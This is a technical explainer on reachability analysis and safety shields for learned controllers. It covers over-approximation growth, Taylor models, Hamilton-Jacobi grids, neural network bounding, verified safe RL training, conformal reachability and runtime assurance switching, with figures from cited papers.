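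The excess can grow quickly. Suppose the system has two state variables, the starting set is an upright square of width 1, and each step rotates every state by 45 degrees around the square's centre. (A frictionless swinging weight behaves roughly like this, with its position and speed as the two variables.) The rotated square stands on its corner and measures $\sqrt{2}$ from side to side, so the smallest upright square around it has width $\sqrt{2}$. The next step rotates this larger square, corners included, and encloses it again. After $t$ steps, the width is $(\sqrt{2})^t$, although the true set never grows:

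| Steps | Width of the true set | Width of the enclosing square | Pieces needed to keep every square at width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The last column shows the effect of cutting the starting square into smaller squares and following each one separately. Each piece still grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per step, so for a horizon of ten the shield has to cut each side into 32 parts. In general it needs $2^H$ pieces, which is also the number of action sequences of length $H$ with two actions available at each step. A check that processes one set per step can therefore require computation that grows exponentially with the horizon if it has to split the set to make up for a badly chosen shape.

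### Tighter shapes and smaller pieces

A better shape for this example is a square that can turn. The shield stores a centre $c$ and a matrix $A$, and describes the set as all points

$$c + Az, \qquad -1 \le z_i \le 1.$$

A rotation multiplies $A$ by another matrix, and the result is exact. The shield encloses the set in an upright square only to measure its width, and doesn't use the square for the next step. After ten steps, one such set gives the correct width of 1, whereas 1,024 upright squares together still give a width of almost 2.

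If the dynamics are nonlinear, no matrix describes the next set exactly. A Taylor model combines a polynomial approximation with an interval large enough to contain its error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) keeps the polynomial linear or nearly linear so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. For $n$ state variables, an axis-aligned box takes $2n$ numbers, the paper's set representation takes about $n^2$, and a full quadratic polynomial takes about $n^3$. With 72 variables, these counts are 144, roughly 5,200 and 373,000.

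The largest system tested has 72 variables and consists of six simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors), with spring-like forces pulling each one towards the centre of the group. For 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, the computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled traces. Samples can only underestimate the true spread, so the real excess may be smaller.

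Plain intervals did much worse in another of their tests, which followed a single quadrotor for ten steps. An interval-based tool was slightly faster, but numerical overflow made its sets infinitely large in up to 95 percent of cases.

Splitting still helps with the errors that remain. In one test, cutting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, it helped less:

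| Method | Horizontal range of the arm's tip | Vertical range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 sampled traces | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| One set | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
| 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

With 512 pieces, the shield can halve the starting range of only nine variables. Halving all 40 would take $2^{40}$ pieces, about 1.1 trillion.

### A grid over the whole state space

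The methods so far follow one policy from one set of starting states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes, for every state, whether any choice of actions can keep the system safe. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from $s$ to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative inside the unsafe set. In discrete time, the computation starts with $V_0(s) = \ell(s)$ and repeats

$$V_h(s) = \min\left\{\, \ell(s),\; \max_a \min_{w \in W} V_{h-1}\big(f(s,a,w)\big) \right\}.$$

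If $V_h(s)$ is positive, the agent can avoid the unsafe states for $h$ steps whatever disturbances occur. $V_h$ is computed by backward induction, with a worst-case distance in place of a probability. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which usually has to be solved numerically on a grid.

The result isn't tied to one policy, and it avoids the growth seen with the rotated square, because the grid can represent a set of any shape down to the size of its cells. But the grid has to cover the whole state space. With 100 points in each of six dimensions, it has $100^6 = 10^{12}$ cells and takes eight terabytes of memory at eight bytes per cell. Doubling the horizon doubles the computing time, while adding a seventh dimension multiplies both time and memory by 100. A single quadrotor has 12 state variables, so its grid would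 need $10^{24}$ cells. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as exact but hard to scale, and notes that they typically assume known dynamics.

The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on the number of state variables rather than the length of the horizon, as it does for backward induction on a table. Traces that pass through the same cell share one entry, but each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells.

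### Bounding a network again and again

Many learning agents use a neural network as their policy, and the model of the dynamics may be a network too. In that case, at each step the policy network maps the state to an action, and the dynamics network maps the state and action to the next state. Checking $k$ steps means bounding the output after $k$ repetitions of this process, which amounts to bounding the output of one very deep network.

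Bounding the two networks separately ignores how the action depends on the state. Suppose a robot's position error $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and its policy corrects half the error at each step. The action is $-0.5x$, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the next error is $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$. But if the shield uses only the two ranges, it must include the case where the error is 1 and the action is 0.5, so its range for the next error is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original width. Linear bounds avoid this by expressing both the action and the next state in terms of $x$, so that $x$ and $-0.5x$ partly cancel.

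Networks also contain nonlinear units, most often ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input $x$ can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, a common upper bound on its output is the straight line

$$\frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

At $x=0$, the true output is zero, but the line is at $-lu/(u-l)$. This gap is 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, and 1 for inputs between −2 and 2. Loose bounds at one step therefore widen the input range at the next, which loosens the bounds further.

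CROWN, a widely used method, works backwards from the output to find linear bounds for the whole network. These are often much tighter than bounds built up layer by layer. A verifier can also split the problem into two cases, one where a unit is active and one where it is inactive. The unit is exactly linear in each case, but $m$ undecided units can produce up to $2^m$ cases. With a fixed limit on splitting, the bounds get looser as the horizon grows.

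The shield can bound all the steps together, or bound them one at a time, starting each from the set computed for the previous step. Shen and Chou compared the two over ten steps for a dynamics network with three layers of 96 units. Bounding the steps together gave slightly tighter sets, but their stepwise method was about 100 times as fast.

### Training a controller that can be verified

A designer can also choose a policy that makes the verifier's work easier. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train a policy and verify it in alternation, and they lengthen the horizon as training progresses:

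1. They start with a policy from an ordinary safe-learning algorithm and divide the set of starting states into a grid of boxes.
2. In phase $k$, the verifier computes a box around all states that the system can reach from each starting box after $k$ steps.
3. If some of these reachable boxes overlap the unsafe states, training continues with a penalty for the overlap. The penalty is differentiable, so training can adjust the policy to shrink the boxes or move them away from danger.
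4. At the end of the phase, the algorithm stores the starting boxes that came close to the unsafe states and keeps training on them later, so that progress at step 30 doesn't undo the safety of step 10.

A long horizon makes this training slow and fills the graphics processor's memory. The algorithm therefore reuses earlier bounds, taking the box for an earlier step as the starting set for the next few steps. Over 20 rounds of training on a single starting box, reuse did not change the training time at five steps but cut it by a factor of more than seven at 20 steps, for example from 186 to 25 seconds in a lane-following task. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, training without reuse took 31 seconds at five steps and 404 at eight, and reuse cut the eight-step time to 50 seconds. Each restart from a box loses the connections between variables, as with the rotated square. Wu and colleagues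 expect this loss to be small because training also tightens the boxes.

A single policy often can't be verified for every starting state, so the algorithm groups the unverified starting boxes by the kind of violation, trains a separate copy of the policy for each group, and repeats until every box has a verified policy. When the system starts, it looks up the policy for its starting state. The vehicle-avoidance task needed two policies, and the two-dimensional quadrotor needed four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones.

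| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Best of six other methods | Starting region verified with one policy | Reward | Best other reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 100% | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 50 | 13 | 99.0% | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 97.6% | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 96.9% | 364 | 374 |
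| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 | 74.7% | 122 | 145 |

The quadrotors make 50 decisions a second, so the proofs cover one second of flight in two dimensions and 0.3 seconds in three. The models are also very small. The dynamics networks have two layers of 6 to 16 units, and the proofs assume that they describe the motion exactly. In the three-dimensional task, the verifier stops splitting at a precision of 0.00625. Cutting the whole starting set into pieces that wide in all 12 dimensions would make about $10^{16}$ pieces, so the algorithm concentrates on the variables that matter most for safety, such as position and angle.

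Beyond the verified steps, the evidence comes from sampling. Wu and colleagues tested ten million starting states per task over full episodes of 500 steps and found no violations by their policies. By the zero-failure formula, this supports a failure rate below about 3 in 10 million for randomly chosen starts, but it doesn't rule out failures. Sampling and proof can give very different results for the other methods. For CAP, a method that penalises predicted costs, sampling found 99.5 percent of the starting region safe in the two-dimensional task with fixed obstacles, but the verifier couldn't prove any of it safe for 50 steps. Nearly all of this difference must come from loose bounds.

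If the set for the last step lay inside the starting set, the same proof would apply indefinitely, and the starting set would serve much like the invariant safe set of a fallback. A drone flying to a distant goal doesn't return to its starting set, so the proof covers it only through the last step. Wu and colleagues name this weaker guarantee as the main limitation of their method, though they consider it more practical than searching for an invariant set.

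Later methods also train networks to be easier to verify. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) proposes another way to train neural-network policies to meet safety specifications. Shen and Chou add the widths of the reachable sets to the training penalty for both policies and dynamics models. Across 1,000 random starting sets, this made the reachable sets much tighter and reduced accuracy only slightly. When they made the horizon up to five times longer on a quadrotor, the sets from the discrete-time model stayed fairly stable, but those for a neural controller in continuous time grew much looser, and some became infinite.

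### When the dynamics are unknown

Ma and colleagues drop the assumption that the dynamics are known and deterministic. They learn a model, compare its predictions with new data, and use conformal prediction to choose an error margin large enough to cover a given share of cases. With 1,000 test traces and a target of 90 percent, for example, the margin is the 901st smallest error. Reachability analysis then adds the margin to each predicted state and checks whether the resulting set is safe.

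The margins have to hold for all steps of a trace together. The union bound can ensure this by dividing the permitted 10 percent failure rate among the steps. With 50 steps, each step may fail in 0.2 percent of cases, so its margin is the 999th smallest of the 1,000 errors. With 100 steps, the margin is the largest error, and for any longer horizon 1,000 traces are too few to give a finite margin. Ma and colleagues also used a method that sets the margins for the whole trace at once, but in most of their tests it gave nearly the same result.

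They then check the sets for 2,000 new starting states. If a share $\hat x$ of them passes, their theorem puts the probability of a safe trace at no less than

$$\left(\hat x - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of starting states, $\alpha$ is the share of traces that the margins may miss, and $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample. With the published settings of $N=2{,}000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the result is about 0.83 even if every starting state passes. The guarantee thus leaves room for a violation in one trace out of six, and a stricter one would require more data. The theorem also assumes that the margins hold with 90 percent probability from every single starting state. Standard conformal prediction ensures this only on average, so the errors could be concentrated in the most dangerous states.

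This result relies on sampled starting states, so it is not a proof for every state in a starting region, but it covers random dynamics and model error, which the 2024 proofs leave out. Ma and colleagues tested it on seven tasks with up to 72 state variables. In one, balancing a pole on a cart, their policy had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the quadrotors, two of the other methods did about as well, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place.

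### Switching by simulation or by reachable sets

In aerospace runtime assurance systems, an untrusted controller flies the aircraft until a similar check triggers a switch to a safety controller. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) compares two common checks. One simulates the untrusted controller from several possible current states, and the other computes reachable sets that contain all the aircraft's possible future states under that controller.

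Reachable sets cover the states between simulated ones, but they don't extend the horizon, so either switch can miss a danger beyond it. Miller and colleagues show this with a three-state example that works like the conveyor belt. To guarantee safety, the switch has to keep the system in states from which the safety controller can recover, as in model predictive shielding. The set of these states is hard to compute in general, and Miller and colleagues had a formula for it only in their cruise-control task. In their other tasks, the switches checked only for unsafe states.

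In all the tasks, a follower has to keep a safe distance from a leader. The table gives the time per switching decision and the share of time during which the untrusted controller was in charge, as ranges over three starting conditions (one for the fleet):

| Task | Simulation: time | Untrusted controller in use | Reachable sets: time | Untrusted controller in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.9 to 1.0 ms | 66 to 70% | 5 to 11 ms | 12 to 19% |
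| Turning vehicles | 7 ms | 65 to 69% | 38 to 40 ms | 20 to 36% |
| Turning vehicles, obstacle | 27 to 28 ms | 51 to 52% | 92 to 97 ms | 76 to 78% |
| Aircraft in 3D | 361 to 375 ms | 66% | 178 to 193 ms | 65 to 66% |
| Fleet with four followers | no result | no result | 876 ms | 54% |

Reachable sets took longer than the simulations they replace in the three simplest tasks, and in two of them they also kept the untrusted controller from running much of the time. In the aircraft task, they were faster than simulation.

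The simulation switch allowed collisions in two of the three cruise-control tests. The results also list a collision for the reachable-set switch in one of those tests, which shouldn't be possible if the system starts in the recoverable set and the switch keeps it there. Miller and colleagues don't explain this entry. The same switch had no violations in a separate test of 100 random cruise-control scenarios.

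They also trained a neural network to do the switching, with a large penalty for violations. It took only 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision and caused no collisions in any of the tests. In the aircraft task, it left the untrusted controller in charge 86 to 89 percent of the time. But their safety theorem applies only to a policy that is optimal under the penalised reward, and training doesn't guarantee that the network's policy is optimal.
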